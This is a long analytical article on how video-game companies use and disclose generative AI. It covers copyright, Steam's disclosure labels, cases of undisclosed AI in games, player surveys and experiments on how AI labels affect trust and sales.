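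A studio can have a legal right to use someone's work without that person's agreement. Studios that care about consent can train models on their own art or pay for licensed material. The contract that ended the American video-game performers' strike in 2025 requires studios to get an actor's consent before making a digital copy of their voice or appearance, but most illustrators have no such contract.

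### Copyright in AI-generated work

Studios also have a commercial reason for caution, since they may not own what their AI makes. American copyright protects only work with a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025, in a case about a picture whose owner named a machine as its sole author. Two months earlier, the US Copyright Office had concluded that writing prompts does not by itself give a person enough control over the result to count as its author, at least with the technology then available.

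Under the rule, a game can still be protected by copyright if some of it is AI-generated. In 2023 the Copyright Office protected the author's text and her arrangement of words and images in *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic with AI-generated pictures, but not the individual pictures. By the same reasoning, a studio would own its human-written story and the way it combined the game's parts, but a rival might be free to copy an AI-generated sword. If an artist substantially repaints the sword, copyright covers what the artist added.

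A studio can accept that risk for a sword, but it would be foolish to accept it for a main character who might later appear on T-shirts and in films. Epic's Disney game has some protection because Disney already owns the famous characters. A new hero taken straight from an AI model would have much less. Trademark law can protect a character's name and sometimes its image as a brand, but it does not stop every kind of copying.

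The same problem affects code. If Stirrup only described what he wanted and the agent wrote the rest, he may own little of his game's code. This hardly matters if the game is bad and nobody wants to copy it. A company can also protect its code by keeping it secret, but AI has recently become very good at decompiling programs.

### The Blizzard contract

Workers at Blizzard, one of Xbox's companies, now have a formal say in its use of AI. On 9 September 2026, the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a large American union, announced that they had approved contracts covering nearly 1,900 people, including the teams behind *World of Warcraft*, *Overwatch*, *Diablo* and *Hearthstone* and the company's testers. CWA's announcement describes the AI provision in only one phrase, which is that Blizzard must "discuss, evaluate, and bargain over" the use of AI in the workplace.

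PC Gamer's *Blizzard must now 'discuss, evaluate, and bargain' its AI usage* interprets this as applying whenever Blizzard wants to introduce generative AI. The announcement doesn't mention a ban or a veto. Under American labour law, both sides must bargain in good faith, but neither has to agree. Blizzard could probably still adopt a tool that many of its artists dislike, but it would have to discuss it with their union, which would make an overnight order like Epic's much harder to give.

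Other parts of the contract may matter as much to someone worried about AI. Laid-off workers get four extra weeks of severance pay and, for 14 months after their layoff is announced, a right to return to open positions in any of Blizzard's unionised teams. These terms apply whatever the reason for the layoff, so nobody has to prove that AI caused it.

The contract took two years to negotiate. In *After Years Of Company Stalling, Blizzard Workers Win Mega-Contract*, Grayson (2026) quotes employees who say management wasted time until the last month and resisted putting even long-standing benefits, such as free copies of Blizzard's games, in writing. The contract covers only Blizzard's unionised teams, so it gives no rights to the people who make *Call of Duty* or *Candy Crush*, or to a strategist at head office.

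## Whether games companies hide their use of AI

In another of his posts, Stirrup wrote that gaming was "the only industry pretending not to use AI". Parrish replied that it was hardly pretending, since so many new demos on Steam used AI and some publishers talked about it too much. But Parrish added that there seemed to be news every day of a game failing to disclose AI, which sounds like the pretending Stirrup described.

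### What counts as pretending

A company pretends not to use AI if it denies using it while knowing that it does. A company that advertises its AI tools is not pretending, and neither is one that declares its AI use because a shop requires it. However, a vague declaration can hide how much AI the company used.

Silence about AI is harder to judge. Nobody expects a studio to announce that its accountants use a chatbot, but silence is misleading when people have good reason to take it as a "no". For example, if a shop requires developers to declare AI-generated art, customers will reasonably assume that a game without a declaration has none.

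Some large games companies promote AI openly. In October 2025 Electronic Arts (EA), which publishes *Battlefield*, announced a partnership with Stability AI, a maker of image generators. The same month Krafton, the South Korean publisher of *PUBG*, said it would become an "AI first" company. But people deciding whether to buy a game rarely read such announcements.

### Steam's disclosure rule

In 2023 Valve, the American company that runs Steam, turned away some games with AI-generated art over doubts about copyright. In January 2024 it began accepting most such games, but required developers to describe their use of AI in a survey before release. Valve shows much of each answer on the game's store page, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026).

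The rule covers content that developers make with AI before release, such as a painted backdrop, and content that AI generates during play, such as a character's replies. For content generated during play, Valve's *Content Survey* also requires developers to explain how they will stop the AI from producing anything illegal. Valve does not accept games that use AI to generate explicit sexual content during play.

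Valve's older AI disclosure rule for Steam listed code alongside art and sound, so a programmer who had used a coding assistant could reasonably have thought that it applied. Valve narrowed the rule in January 2026, writing in the new form that "efficiency gains through the use of these tools is not the focus" (quoted by GosuGamers). The rule now focuses on content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", including artwork, sound, story and translation. It also covers anything on the game's store page. In *Valve softens Steam AI disclosure to distinguish "efficiency gains"*, McGlynn (2026) treated the change as a softening of the rule.

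Under the new wording, a studio must declare an AI-translated menu or an AI-made advertising banner, but not an agent that fixes crashes or a chatbot that summarises meetings. It's less clear whether a studio must declare its use of AI in a game with hand-drawn art and entirely vibe-coded software. Players never see the code, but everything they do in the game depends on it, and the wording's phrase "not the focus" doesn't clearly mean "exempt".

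This rule would not require Xbox to declare most of what Stirrup could have seen at head office. If "hundreds at Xbox" use AI for research, planning and code, Xbox can leave all of it out of Steam's survey without breaking the rule or misleading anyone who understands it. But many players probably don't know what the rule exempts, and may take a page without a disclosure to mean that the developer used no AI.

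### Who checks the answers

Valve's staff compare the survey with the game and its store page before release. According to The Dispute Index, Valve said on 3 November 2026 that its staff also check whether developers have properly disclosed AI use, and that reviews were taking up to 12 business days. *Valve just changed its Steam release rules amid a flood of AI* (Dent, 2026) reported that Valve was changing its release rules to clear a backlog of new games, many made with AI.

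Reviewers can notice that a character is improvising its lines, but they usually can't tell how an artist made a finished texture. They also have little time for each game, because developers released 29,554 games on Steam in the first 11 months of 2026, or nearly 90 a day, according to GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*. Customers can report a game, and Valve investigates. Undisclosed AI seems to come to light mainly when players spot a mistake, so the studios that get caught are probably the careless ones.

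The system is also weaker after release, because a developer must contact Steam's support staff to change its survey answers, and many big games add new art every few weeks. A studio could honestly declare no AI at launch, then forget to update the answer when it sells an AI-made costume a year later.

Players can easily miss even an honest AI disclosure on Steam. TheGamer's *Steam Users Beg For Clearer AI Warnings* calls the disclosure "a tiny little footnote at the bottom of the store page". Steam has no filter that excludes games with these disclosures, so players who want to avoid them have to check each page or install a browser extension.

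### The Xbox, PlayStation and Epic stores

The Epic Games Store, Steam's smaller rival on PC, had no comparable disclosure in November 2025, according to The Dispute Index. The Xbox and PlayStation stores don't appear to require one for AI-made art or sound either. Activision's statement about generative AI in *Black Ops 6* appeared on Steam because Valve requires it, but people buying the game from Xbox got no equivalent notice.

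Xbox does police its store in other ways. In October 2026 it was cracking down on low-effort games that sell mainly because they offer easy achievements, the virtual badges players collect (Carless, 2026, *The hidden AI signifier in Next Fest*). It could presumably require AI disclosures too. Stirrup said users want the truth, and a rule like Valve's would give it to them in a more useful form than "We're using AI".

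### The argument over labels

Epic's Tim Sweeney wants Steam to drop its AI disclosures. In November 2025 he wrote that an AI tag is relevant to art exhibitions, where people care about authorship, and to marketplaces where buyers need to know who owns the rights. He argued that it makes no sense for game stores because AI "will be involved in nearly all future ..." (quoted in PocketGamer.biz).

By June 2026, Tim Sweeney was blunter, calling Valve's AI disclosure requirement "really irresponsible". He told PC Gamer that developers need to be on Steam to reach players, but have to accept a "Scarlet Letter of AI" that attracts people who want to "kill the game", according to Techdirt's *No, Tim Sweeney, Valve Isn’t ‘Irresponsible’ For Having An AI Disclosure Tag*.

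These arguments are in tension. If almost every game will soon have the label, players will learn very little from it, but it also can't harm any one game much. If the label is costing developers sales now, some players must find it informative.

Ayi Sánchez, an artist at Valve, compared dropping the label to selling food without a list of ingredients, according to GamesRadar+'s *Valve artist says that's "like saying food products shouldn't have their ingredients"*. This is a good answer to Sweeney's first argument, because nearly all bread contains salt, but people on a low-salt diet still want to know how much. Mike Bithell, a game developer, called the case for less-informed customers "a wild stance". PC Gamer reported that 88.4% of games workers in a GamesIndustry.biz survey thought Valve should force developers to declare any use of generative AI. Such a requirement would be much broader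 than the present rule.

Sweeney's second argument is stronger, because the label treats very different games alike. A studio that used AI to translate one menu gets the same heading as one that generated everything, and players who never read the details may avoid both. The rule also hurts honest developers more than dishonest ones. A more specific label and better enforcement would reduce both problems. Removing the label would mainly help studios whose customers would object to their use of AI.

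The size of the penalty is unclear. Outlook Respawn's *Epic CEO Sweeney Slams Steam's Mandatory AI Disclosure Tags* cites a 53% drop in reviews for games with the label. But small games are more likely to have the label and also attract fewer reviews, so the label may cause little of that difference.

Sweeney has a commercial interest in this, since Epic competes with Steam and is adding AI to the Unreal engine. He and Stirrup both think AI will be everywhere in games, but Sweeney concludes that shops needn't mention it, while Stirrup wanted companies to be open about using it.

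### Disclosures at Steam Next Fest

TheGamer reported that the share of Steam Next Fest demos disclosing AI use rose from one in five in June 2026 to one in three in October. These figures come from counting the entries with an AI disclosure on SteamDB, an independent site that catalogues Steam's data, and dividing by the total.

The counts depend on which entries are checked, because Steam lists a game and its demo as separate products and developers often put the AI disclosure only on the game. The table combines counts from Cartic P's *Steam Next Fest is not a gamejam* (2026), PC Gamer's *Steam Next Fest's top played games* and Engadget's *Around a fifth of Steam Next Fest demos*.

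| Event and source | With disclosure | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Cartic P | 507 | About 2,960 | 17% |
| June 2026, Cartic P | 1,163 | 4,382 | 26.5% |
| June 2026, PC Gamer (demo entries only) | 551 | 4,397 | 12.5% |
| June 2026, Engadget | 1,704 | 8,700 | 19.5% |
| October 2026, Cartic P | Not given | 7,000 to 8,200 | Up to 36% |

Engadget's total is close to the sum of the other two June totals, so "one in five" probably comes from adding games and demos. By Cartic P's figures, the share rose from about a quarter to a little over a third, which is still a large change in four months, especially since the event had grown so much.

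The count cannot show whether studios are using more AI or disclosing more of their use. Some developers may have started disclosing because they had seen others get caught, but others still don't. Earlier in the year, Aftermath, a games news site, found demos with art that looked AI-generated but no disclosure, though art can look AI-generated when it isn't.

The count also gives every disclosure the same weight. The *Tomb Raider* remake has one even though its studio, Crystal Dynamics, described the final content as "human-crafted". *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* points out that such a game shouldn't need a disclosure under the new rule unless the studio used AI in its marketing.

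Figures for all new games on Steam show the same trend. Developers disclosed AI in 12% of games released in 2024 and almost 42% of those released in the first 11 months of 2026, according to GamesRadar+. *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示* (松本, 2026) reports that a Reddit user who analysed about 63,600 releases put the share for October 2026 at 49.9%. Art was the most common use, at 63%, followed by text and translation at 30%. Some developers also declared using AI for code (16%), although Valve no longer puts much emphasis on it. In 8% of cases, the developer had used AI only for the store page.

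Thousands of developers therefore publicly admit that they use AI, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the industry pretends not to. Most of them are very small, though. Among 2026 releases, 47% of those with fewer than ten reviews had a disclosure, compared with 14% of those with at least 1,000. Some well-known games do disclose, including *Crimson Desert* and *NBA 2K27*. Other well-known games may not contain AI-made content, or their publishers may be hiding it, and we can't tell which from the count. Stirrup was mainly talking about companies like Xbox, so disclosures by small studios don't fully answer him.

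### Clair Obscur and the Indie Game Awards

The best-known case of a studio losing something over undeclared AI involves Sandfall Interactive, the French developer of *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*. On 18 December 2025 the game won Game of the Year and Debut Game at the Indie Game Awards, a small annual event. A week earlier it had won nine prizes, including the top one, at The Game Awards, the industry's most-watched ceremony.

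The Indie Game Awards did not accept games made with generative AI. According to the organisers, a Sandfall representative had agreed when submitting the game that the studio had used none in its development. But Sandfall co-founder François Meurisse had told the Spanish newspaper *El País* earlier in 2025 that the studio used some AI, though not much. The interview began circulating again in December, during an argument about AI at another studio, Larian.

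Sandfall then explained that its AI placeholders came from a brief experiment in 2022. Its testers had missed a few, and it removed them within five days of the game's release in April 2025.

The organisers said that Sandfall confirmed its use of AI on the day of the ceremony, which they had recorded in advance. On 20 December they withdrew both awards. They called the game wonderful and acknowledged that Sandfall had removed the textures, but said it had still broken their rules. Game of the Year went to the puzzle game *Blue Prince*, and Debut Game to the horror game *Sorry We're Closed*. Sandfall kept its prizes from The Game Awards, which had no such rule.

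Sandfall's answer on the submission was wrong, since the rule covered development as well as the finished game. It is less clear that the studio meant to deceive. The person who submitted the game may not have known about an experiment from three years earlier, or the studio may have thought a few abandoned placeholders were too minor to count. Sandfall had also mentioned its use of AI to a national newspaper, which a company trying to hide it would be unlikely to do.

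The penalty seems harsh for textures that most players never noticed, but the organisers had little choice if they wanted to keep their rule. Excusing a small amount of AI in a popular game would have forced them to decide how much was too much for everyone else. Valve's current rule, by contrast, lets a studio use AI placeholders without declaring them if it replaces them before release, so on Steam Sandfall would have had to declare only the few it left in.

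### Other undeclared uses and accusations

11 bit studios, a Polish developer, admitted to a clearer failure over its science-fiction game *The Alters*. In June 2025, soon after the game's release, players found a chatbot's introductory remark in the text on an in-game computer screen and another in the Portuguese subtitles. The studio confirmed that it had left in AI-written placeholder text by mistake and had used AI to translate some late additions, which made up about 0.3% of the game's text. Gamepressure's *Steam Next Fest severely disappointed players. More than 500 games used AI* also calls the use minimal, but cites it as an example of studios admitting to AI only when they get caught.

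Xbox's most relevant case is *Black Ops 6*. Activision released the game in October 2024, nine months after Valve introduced its disclosure rule, but disclosed the use of AI only in February 2025, after players had complained about the six-fingered Santa. If the game contained AI-made assets from the start, Activision left them undeclared for about four months. It never publicly explained the delay, which could have been an oversight.

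Players have accused EA of putting AI-made items in *Battlefield 6*. In October 2025 Rebecka Coutaz, who ran two of the studios behind the game, told the BBC that players would not see anything made by generative AI in it, though her teams used AI in early preparation. Two months later players complained about a picture of a rifle with two barrels in a paid bundle. Kotaku reported new complaints in October 2026, in an article that Parrish links to. If AI did make those items, EA broke an explicit assurance, which would be worse than forgetting to fill in a form. But a strange-looking rifle isn't proof, because human artists make mistakes too.

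Parrish links to another October dispute, over AI art and the Complete Edition of *Total War: Shogun 2*, a strategy game that Sega first published in 2011. The original game predates modern image generators, so the dispute can only concern art added later. As with *Battlefield 6*, the complaints show that players suspected AI, but settling how the art was made would take a statement from the company or the artist's working files.

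Players sometimes wrongly accuse studios of using AI. Parrish also links to a report about a studio that was accused by critics of using AI in its trailer and proved that people had made it. Other studios may not have kept the sketches and early versions that would clear them.

### Concealment in other industries

Stirrup's word "only" fails if people in even one other industry have hidden their use of AI, and there are well-documented examples.

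In music, a band called The Velvet Sundown released two albums in June 2025 and soon had more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify. Its profile presented four named members as real musicians. Journalists and listeners noticed that none of them seemed to have given an interview or played a concert, and that their photographs looked AI-generated. In early July the band changed its profile to say it was a "synthetic music project" that used AI to compose and sing its songs. Inventing four musicians is much more clearly a pretence than leaving a few placeholder textures in a game.

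In journalism, the American technology site CNET began publishing AI-written articles about personal finance in November 2022 under the byline "CNET Money Staff". Readers had to click on the byline to learn that the company had used "automation technology". The news site Futurism drew attention to this in January 2023, and CNET confirmed that it had published 77 such articles. It later corrected 41 of them. CNET had disclosed its use of AI where few readers would look, much as Steam does at the bottom of its pages.

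Office workers hide their use of AI as well. In a 2024 survey of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 52% of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. Many worried that it would make them look replaceable. The survey makes it more believable that hundreds of people at Xbox keep quiet about their use of AI. But it also undermines the idea that games are a special case, because the respondents worked in many industries.

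The games industry may even be more open about AI than some comparable businesses. Valve publishes what developers tell it about their use of AI. Since September 2023, Amazon has asked authors who publish through its Kindle service to tell it about AI-generated text and pictures, but when it introduced the rule, it did not show their answers to readers.

### How much of the claim survives

The claim that gaming is the "only" industry pretending is false, and "pretending" is too strong for the industry as a whole, though it is fair to some companies at some times. 11 bit studios used AI-made text without telling its customers, and Activision may have sold a game for months without a disclosure it owed them. Their silence was misleading, but neither company is known to have told players that it used no AI.

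Stirrup was closer to the truth when he said that leaders in gaming are afraid to talk about AI, though some obviously aren't. Sharma avoided the word in the memo about Xbox Labs. Sweeney is happy to discuss AI on X but doesn't want shops to mention it beside the games they sell. Executives seem most cautious when they are addressing customers, probably because they are worried about losing sales.

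## Whether players object to AI, and to which uses

Stirrup wrote that games companies are slow to adopt AI because "users have negative sentiment", and that "Users want the truth." If he was right about both, a company that talks openly about its AI gives customers the truth they want but loses some of them.

"Negative sentiment" can mean several things. One player may object to all generative AI because of how companies trained it, while another dislikes AI voices but doesn't mind an agent fixing bugs. Either may complain online, as people did with "Microslop", and still buy the game, while others may skip it without complaining. Companies mainly need to know who won't buy, but surveys mostly measure opinions and journalists mostly report complaints.

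### Surveys of players

The best-known survey is by Quantic Foundry (2025), a research company that studies why people play games. Between October and December 2025, it asked 1,799 players how they felt about generative AI in games. Of these, 85% chose an answer below neutral, and 63% chose the most negative answer. Blockchain games, which use the technology behind NFTs, are one of the industry's most disliked ideas, but a slightly smaller share of players (79%) were negative about them when the company surveyed players in 2024.

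The players objected most to AI artwork, music, sound effects, story and dialogue. They objected less to AI that adjusts a game's difficulty to suit the player, which 26% liked and 24% felt neutral about. Quantic Foundry gave no figure for programming, and a reader commenting on the results asked it to include one next time. The omission is unfortunate because Stirrup's own experience was in code, where many players reportedly accept AI.

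Women and non-binary players were 25% to 30% more likely than men to choose the most negative answer. Players who care about story and customisation were more hostile than average, and those who enjoy making a character more powerful were less hostile. But the differences by motivation were tiny. The strongest correlation was 0.15, which accounts for only about 2% of the variation in players' attitudes.

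BCG, a consulting firm, got almost the opposite result at about the same time. In a survey of roughly 3,000 players for BCG's *Video Gaming Report 2026* (2025), only 10% of adults had a negative view of AI-made art and animation, the use they disliked most.

| Use of AI | Negative in Quantic Foundry's survey | Negative among adults in BCG's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI in games generally | 85% | Not given |
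| Art and animation | Among the most disliked uses | 10% |
| Quests (BCG included storylines) | 77% | 7% |
| Dialogue (BCG included computer-controlled characters) | 83% | 5% |
| Adjusting difficulty | About 50% | Not given |

The surveys' findings even conflict on how attitudes to AI vary with age. Only 3% of Quantic Foundry's respondents aged 13 to 17 had a positive attitude, compared with 7% of those aged 18 to 24 and 22% of those aged 45 or over. BCG found that children and young adults were more receptive than older players, and often enthusiastic.

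### Who answered, and who buys

Quantic Foundry's sample was 1,799 people who took its five-minute test of gaming motivations, looked at their results and agreed to answer more questions. Some news reports gave the sample as 1.75 million or "nearly 2 million", which is the number of people who have ever taken the test. A random sample of 1,799 would be accurate to within about two percentage points, but these were volunteers, so the error could be larger.

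GamesMarket's *Quantic Foundry* notes that only some of the extra questions concerned AI, so the respondents probably didn't volunteer in order to complain about it. The sample is more likely to be biased towards enthusiasts. Someone who wants an analysis of their own taste in games probably also reads gaming news and has seen several arguments about AI, both of which are less likely for someone who plays *Candy Crush* casually.

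BCG probably used a panel of paid respondents, as consultancies usually do, and such panels reach more casual players. If its 10% is right for players as a whole, people as hostile as Quantic Foundry's respondents can make up at most about 12% of them. That is possible, but the questions may also explain part of the gap. BCG notes that its respondents were reacting to features they had not yet experienced, and warns that a wave of poor AI-made games could quickly turn them against AI. For example, players who like the idea of a character that remembers last week's conversation may change their minds if it talks nonsense. BCG also advises games companies and is optimistic about AI, so its description of players as "generally not concerned" deserves some caution.

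Enthusiasts' opinion of AI seems to have worsened. In 2024, 46% of Quantic Foundry's respondents were negative about AI-generated quests and dialogue. A year later, when the survey asked about each separately, the figures were 77% and 83%. The earlier survey included quests and dialogue in a list of assorted game features, while the later one asked about them alongside other questions on AI, which may have made people more critical. But that seems unlikely to explain a rise of more than 30 points, and developers' opinions also worsened over the same period.

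A company would be mistaken to ignore enthusiasts because they are few. In a June 2026 survey of 5,339 players for Bain & Company's *Gaming Report* (2026), the fifth who spent the most accounted for about three-quarters of all spending. If a tenth of those people stopped buying and everyone else carried on, the industry would lose about 7.5% of its revenue, compared with 2.5% if a tenth of the other four-fifths stopped instead. The people who take motivation tests are not necessarily the biggest spenders, many of whom play phone games, but the two groups surely overlap.

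Age matters for the same reason. About 86% of teenagers spend money on games in a typical month, according to Bain & Company, compared with 36% of players in their sixties. If teenagers are as hostile to AI as Quantic Foundry's results suggest, the industry has a problem with some of its most reliable customers, though it has much less to worry about if BCG is right about them. A more informative survey would recruit players at random, ask about each use of AI separately and then check what the respondents buy.

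### Whether players want to know

Stirrup's claim that people want the truth has better evidence, although it comes from outside games. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults from a randomly recruited panel. Of these, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text came from AI or from people, and 53% had little or no confidence that they could tell.

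Pew's question is about things people look at and read, which in a game means the assets that ship with it. It gives little reason to think that players want to be told when a strategist uses AI in a spreadsheet. Players who do want to know whether AI was used may have different reasons. Some may want to avoid AI, some may want to judge whether a strange-looking hand is a mistake or a clue, and others may resent having to guess.

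### Larian and its concept art

In December 2025, Larian Studios' use of generative AI tested whether players would accept AI that stayed out of the finished game. Larian, the Belgian developer of the role-playing game *Baldur's Gate 3*, had recently revealed its next game, *Divinity*, when Bloomberg published an interview with Larian's chief executive, Swen Vincke. Bloomberg wrote that the studio was "pushing hard" on generative AI and often used it to explore ideas, fill out presentations, develop concept art and write placeholder text. Vincke said *Divinity* would contain no AI-generated art, voices or writing.

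Some fans treated this as a betrayal, according to PC Gamer's *Baldur's Gate 3 developer Larian defends itself as fans react*. Selena Tobin, an artist who had worked on *Baldur's Gate 3*, wrote that she had loved her job there "until AI" and urged the studio to change direction. Others worried that placeholders would slip into the game, as they had in *Clair Obscur*. Some argued that using AI even for early ideas meant replacing human ones.

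Vincke replied that Bloomberg had described the work wrongly. Larian's artists used AI to look for references, much as they used Google and art books, and to rough out a composition before drawing something original. The studio employed 72 artists, 23 of them concept artists, and was hiring more. Michael Douse, its publishing director, contrasted Larian with companies that sell AI-made assets or use AI to justify layoffs, and wrote that he was "not entirely sure we are the ideal target for the level of scorn".

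Douse had a point, because Vincke had told GameSpot much the same thing in April 2025 and hardly anyone had noticed. Larian's use of AI had apparently changed little by December, so the reaction differed mostly because of the timing and the wording. People were now paying attention to the studio because of *Divinity*, and a phrase like "pushing hard" is easier to be angry about than an account of mock-up levels.

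In January 2026, Vincke and his colleagues answered questions on Reddit. He said Larian would stop using generative AI while developing concept art, so that nobody could doubt where the art came from. Adam Smith, the writing director, said the game's dialogue and journal entries would contain no generated text. A small group had tried generating text, and he rated the results "3/10 at best", according to VGC's *Larian backtracks on AI use for Divinity concept art and writing*.

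Vincke said that Larian's departments were still trying out AI to test ideas faster, and that if the studio ever generated assets for a game, it would use a model trained on data Larian owned. That condition answers the objection about consent, but not the one about jobs. PC Gamer's *Larian swears off gen AI concept art tools* still expressed unease, partly because Vincke didn't say what the departments were trying.

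Larian's openness therefore brought it a month of anger and led it to give up a tool that Vincke had described as a minor convenience. Studios that used AI in the same way and said nothing avoided that anger. Whether Larian will lose any sales is unknown, because it was still working on *Divinity* in November 2026, when GamesRadar+ published *Baldur's Gate 3 boss says there's still "a lot of work"*. Players who were angry in 2025 may have forgotten by the time they can buy the game, or may decide that Larian's concession was enough.

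### ARC Raiders and its voices

*ARC Raiders* is a better test of whether AI use affects what players buy, because they could hear the AI in the game's voices. Embark Studios, its Swedish developer, released it on 30 October 2025 with a general statement on Steam that the studio might use AI-based tools to help create content. Embark had used similar voices in its previous game, *The Finals*, and people had complained about those too.

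Embark paid actors for their recording sessions, and paid some of them again to license their voices for text-to-speech software. According to KitGuru, it used the software mostly for the "ping" system, in which a character says aloud what object or place a player has marked for teammates. The game has many objects, and each voice needs a line for every one. This is generative AI by the usual definition, although Embark had earlier argued that it was not. But the actors had at least agreed to have their voices used this way.

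Rick Lane, who reviewed the game for Eurogamer, found the explanation unconvincing. He called the AI voices "abhorrent", both "ethically and artistically", and gave the game two stars out of five, according to 80 Level's *Eurogamer's 2/5 ARC Raiders Review Splits the Gaming Community*. Few critics went as far. The game averages 87 out of 100 on OpenCritic's *ARC Raiders* page, which collects reviews, and 91% of critics recommend it, including some who disliked the voices.

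ARC Raiders sold more than four million copies in its first two weeks and 14 million by March 2026, and peaked at 960,000 simultaneous players, according to Unreal Engine (2026). By August it had sold 16.2 million copies and earned $552.8 million (GamingBolt, *ARC Raiders Has Sold 16.2 Million Units*). By November it had sold more than 17 million.

Berlik (2026), in *ARC Raiders sprzedało się w 17 milionach kopii*, reports that interest has since fallen and that the publisher, Nexon, expects lower revenue at the end of 2026. Berlik writes that a big October update failed to stop some players from leaving, while 문 (2026), in *고맙다, 메이플·FC 온라인" 넥슨 3분기 실적 전망치 '상회'*, reports that it brought old players back and attracted new ones. Both accounts could be true, and neither attributes the decline to AI. Most online games lose players in their second year.

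These sales show that a disclosed and widely criticised use of AI doesn't have to ruin a game, but the AI voices may still have reduced sales. If they put off 5% of buyers, the game would otherwise have sold about 17.9 million copies, and nobody outside Embark would have noticed the difference. Each copy had earned an average of $34 by August, so the 900,000 lost sales would be worth about $30 million, probably much more than actors would have charged to read the lines. The true loss could be anywhere from zero to well above that, so the game's success doesn't prove that the AI voices were a good commercial decision.

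Embark moved partway towards its critics' position. Its chief executive, Patrick Söderlund, said the studio had recorded actors reading some of the lines after release because "a real professional actor is better than AI". The studio kept AI as a production tool, for example to try out 15 versions of a line before choosing one to record, according to PC Gamer's *Embark CEO says 'a real professional actor is better than AI'*. Söderlund gave quality as the reason for the change, so it is hard to say how much the complaints contributed.

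In February 2026, Bloomberg's *AI Mistakes Are Infuriating Gamers as Developers Seek Savings* reported that Embark had called the backlash against AI in games "sensational". A year after Arc Raiders came out, its executive producer, Aleksander Grøndal, was still explaining the game's AI voices. In PC Gamer's *'There was some really fair criticism'*, he conceded the point quoted in the title, but the studio maintained that recording every line would have been impractical. GamesRadar+'s *Arc Raiders had to use AI voices, dev insists* reported another defence, that actors would "go crazy" if they had to read all the lines. Some actors might still choose to take the work.

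### A RuneScape trailer and a false accusation

Jagex, the British developer of the online role-playing game *RuneScape*, took down a trailer in 2026 in a dispute over generative AI. Parrish cites this as one of several signs that players hate the technology. The removal does suggest that Jagex took the complaints seriously. *RuneScape* earns much of its money from monthly memberships, which an angry player can quickly cancel, whereas someone who has bought *ARC Raiders* has already paid. But withdrawing a trailer is also one of the easiest concessions a games company can make. Jagex didn't have to remove anything from the game or re-record an actor, so it might have done the same even if it expected only a handful of cancellations.

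Also in 2026, players' dislike of AI hurt the studio that critics wrongly accused of using AI in its reveal trailer. Some artists now record their screens while they paint so they can answer such accusations.

False accusations of AI use happen partly because some studios use AI without declaring it. Players know this, so they inspect everyone's work for odd fingers and smooth faces. As image generators improve, obvious mistakes become rarer and players guess less accurately. They may then find a person's stylised drawing more suspicious than a polished AI image.

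### Experiments on disclosure

Cases like these can't separate the effect of disclosing AI from the effect of using it, or from everything else people think about a game. Researchers can isolate the effect of disclosure in an experiment by showing two groups the same thing and telling only one that AI was involved.

In 2025 Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, of the University of Arizona, published 13 such experiments on trust. In one, students trusted a professor who disclosed using AI for grading 16% less. Trust fell by 18% when a company told investors that it had used AI in its advertising, and by 20% when a graphic designer told clients about using AI. Trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and softer wording did not prevent this. The drop was smaller among people who liked technology.

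They also found that people lost more trust when a third party exposed someone's use of AI than when the person admitted it. Whether a studio does better financially by admitting its use therefore depends on the chance of getting caught. If, for example, an admission costs a studio 5% of its sales and exposure costs 10%, keeping quiet costs less on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one in two. That chance may be high for a six-fingered Santa, but it is close to zero for a chatbot that helps with a business plan, which would explain why executives say so little about ordinary office use.

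The most striking result on purchases, as opposed to trust, comes from a 2019 study by Xueming Luo and colleagues of sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as well as the company's skilled staff. When it said at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers became curt and thought the chatbot knew less, even though it used the same script.

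A game buyer would probably not react so strongly. The customers in that experiment had to talk to the machine, knew nothing else about it and could hang up. Someone considering *ARC Raiders* had reviews, videos and friends who were already playing. Art is a closer comparison. In six experiments with 2,965 people, published in 2023, C. Blaine Horton Jr. and colleagues found that participants valued pictures less if a label attributed them to AI. This happened even when people could not tell the pictures from human work or believed that a person had collaborated with the machine. So players may value a game made with AI less even if the studio says its artists were in charge.

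Together these experiments suggest that the AI label does some harm regardless of the work's quality, and that it does the most harm when buyers know little else about the product. If so, it would hurt a small, unknown game more than a famous one. Valve could measure this quite easily by hiding the AI disclosure from a random half of Steam's visitors for a month and comparing sales between the two groups, though customers who want the label might resent the experiment.

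### The case for disclosing anyway

A drop in sales after a studio discloses its use of AI can mean that the information was worth having, so it is not necessarily a reason for companies to say as little as they can. Buyers who would have declined the game if they had known how it was made did not get what they thought they were paying for, even if they would never have noticed the difference. Free-range eggs taste much like other eggs, but people pay more for them because they care how the hens live. Players may likewise care whether an actor agreed to the copying of their voice.

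Disclosure also helps studios that don't use AI. Without it, a studio that pays illustrators gets no credit for that, has to compete on price with one that doesn't, and may still be suspected of using AI by its customers. If a reliable rule required studios to disclose AI in shipped assets, players could take the absence of a disclosure as evidence that a game's assets were made without it. Such a rule would also have made it easier for the makers of the wrongly accused trailer to answer the accusation.

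Openness may even reduce hostility in the long run. In 2016 the US state of Vermont made food companies label genetically modified ingredients. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found in 2018 that opposition to genetically modified food fell by 19% in Vermont relative to the rest of the country, although many people had expected the labels to frighten shoppers. Plain labels may have given shoppers a feeling of control, or shoppers may have got used to seeing them on familiar products. The Vermont result is probably the best evidence for Stirrup's hope that people would "accept and move forward".

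AI labels on games have so far not calmed people down the way Vermont's labels seem to have. Disclosures on Steam multiplied between 2024 and late 2025, while Quantic Foundry's respondents became much more negative about AI. The labels may not have caused that shift, because many other things changed in those years, including layoffs and the amount of bad AI art online.

### The case that labels mislead

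Tim Sweeney makes the best argument against broad labels, which is that they treat a game with one AI-translated menu like a fully generated one. If the label leads a shopper to expect a lifeless story, it leaves them less well informed about the game's quality. The experiments support this worry, because people marked down work that they couldn't distinguish from a person's.

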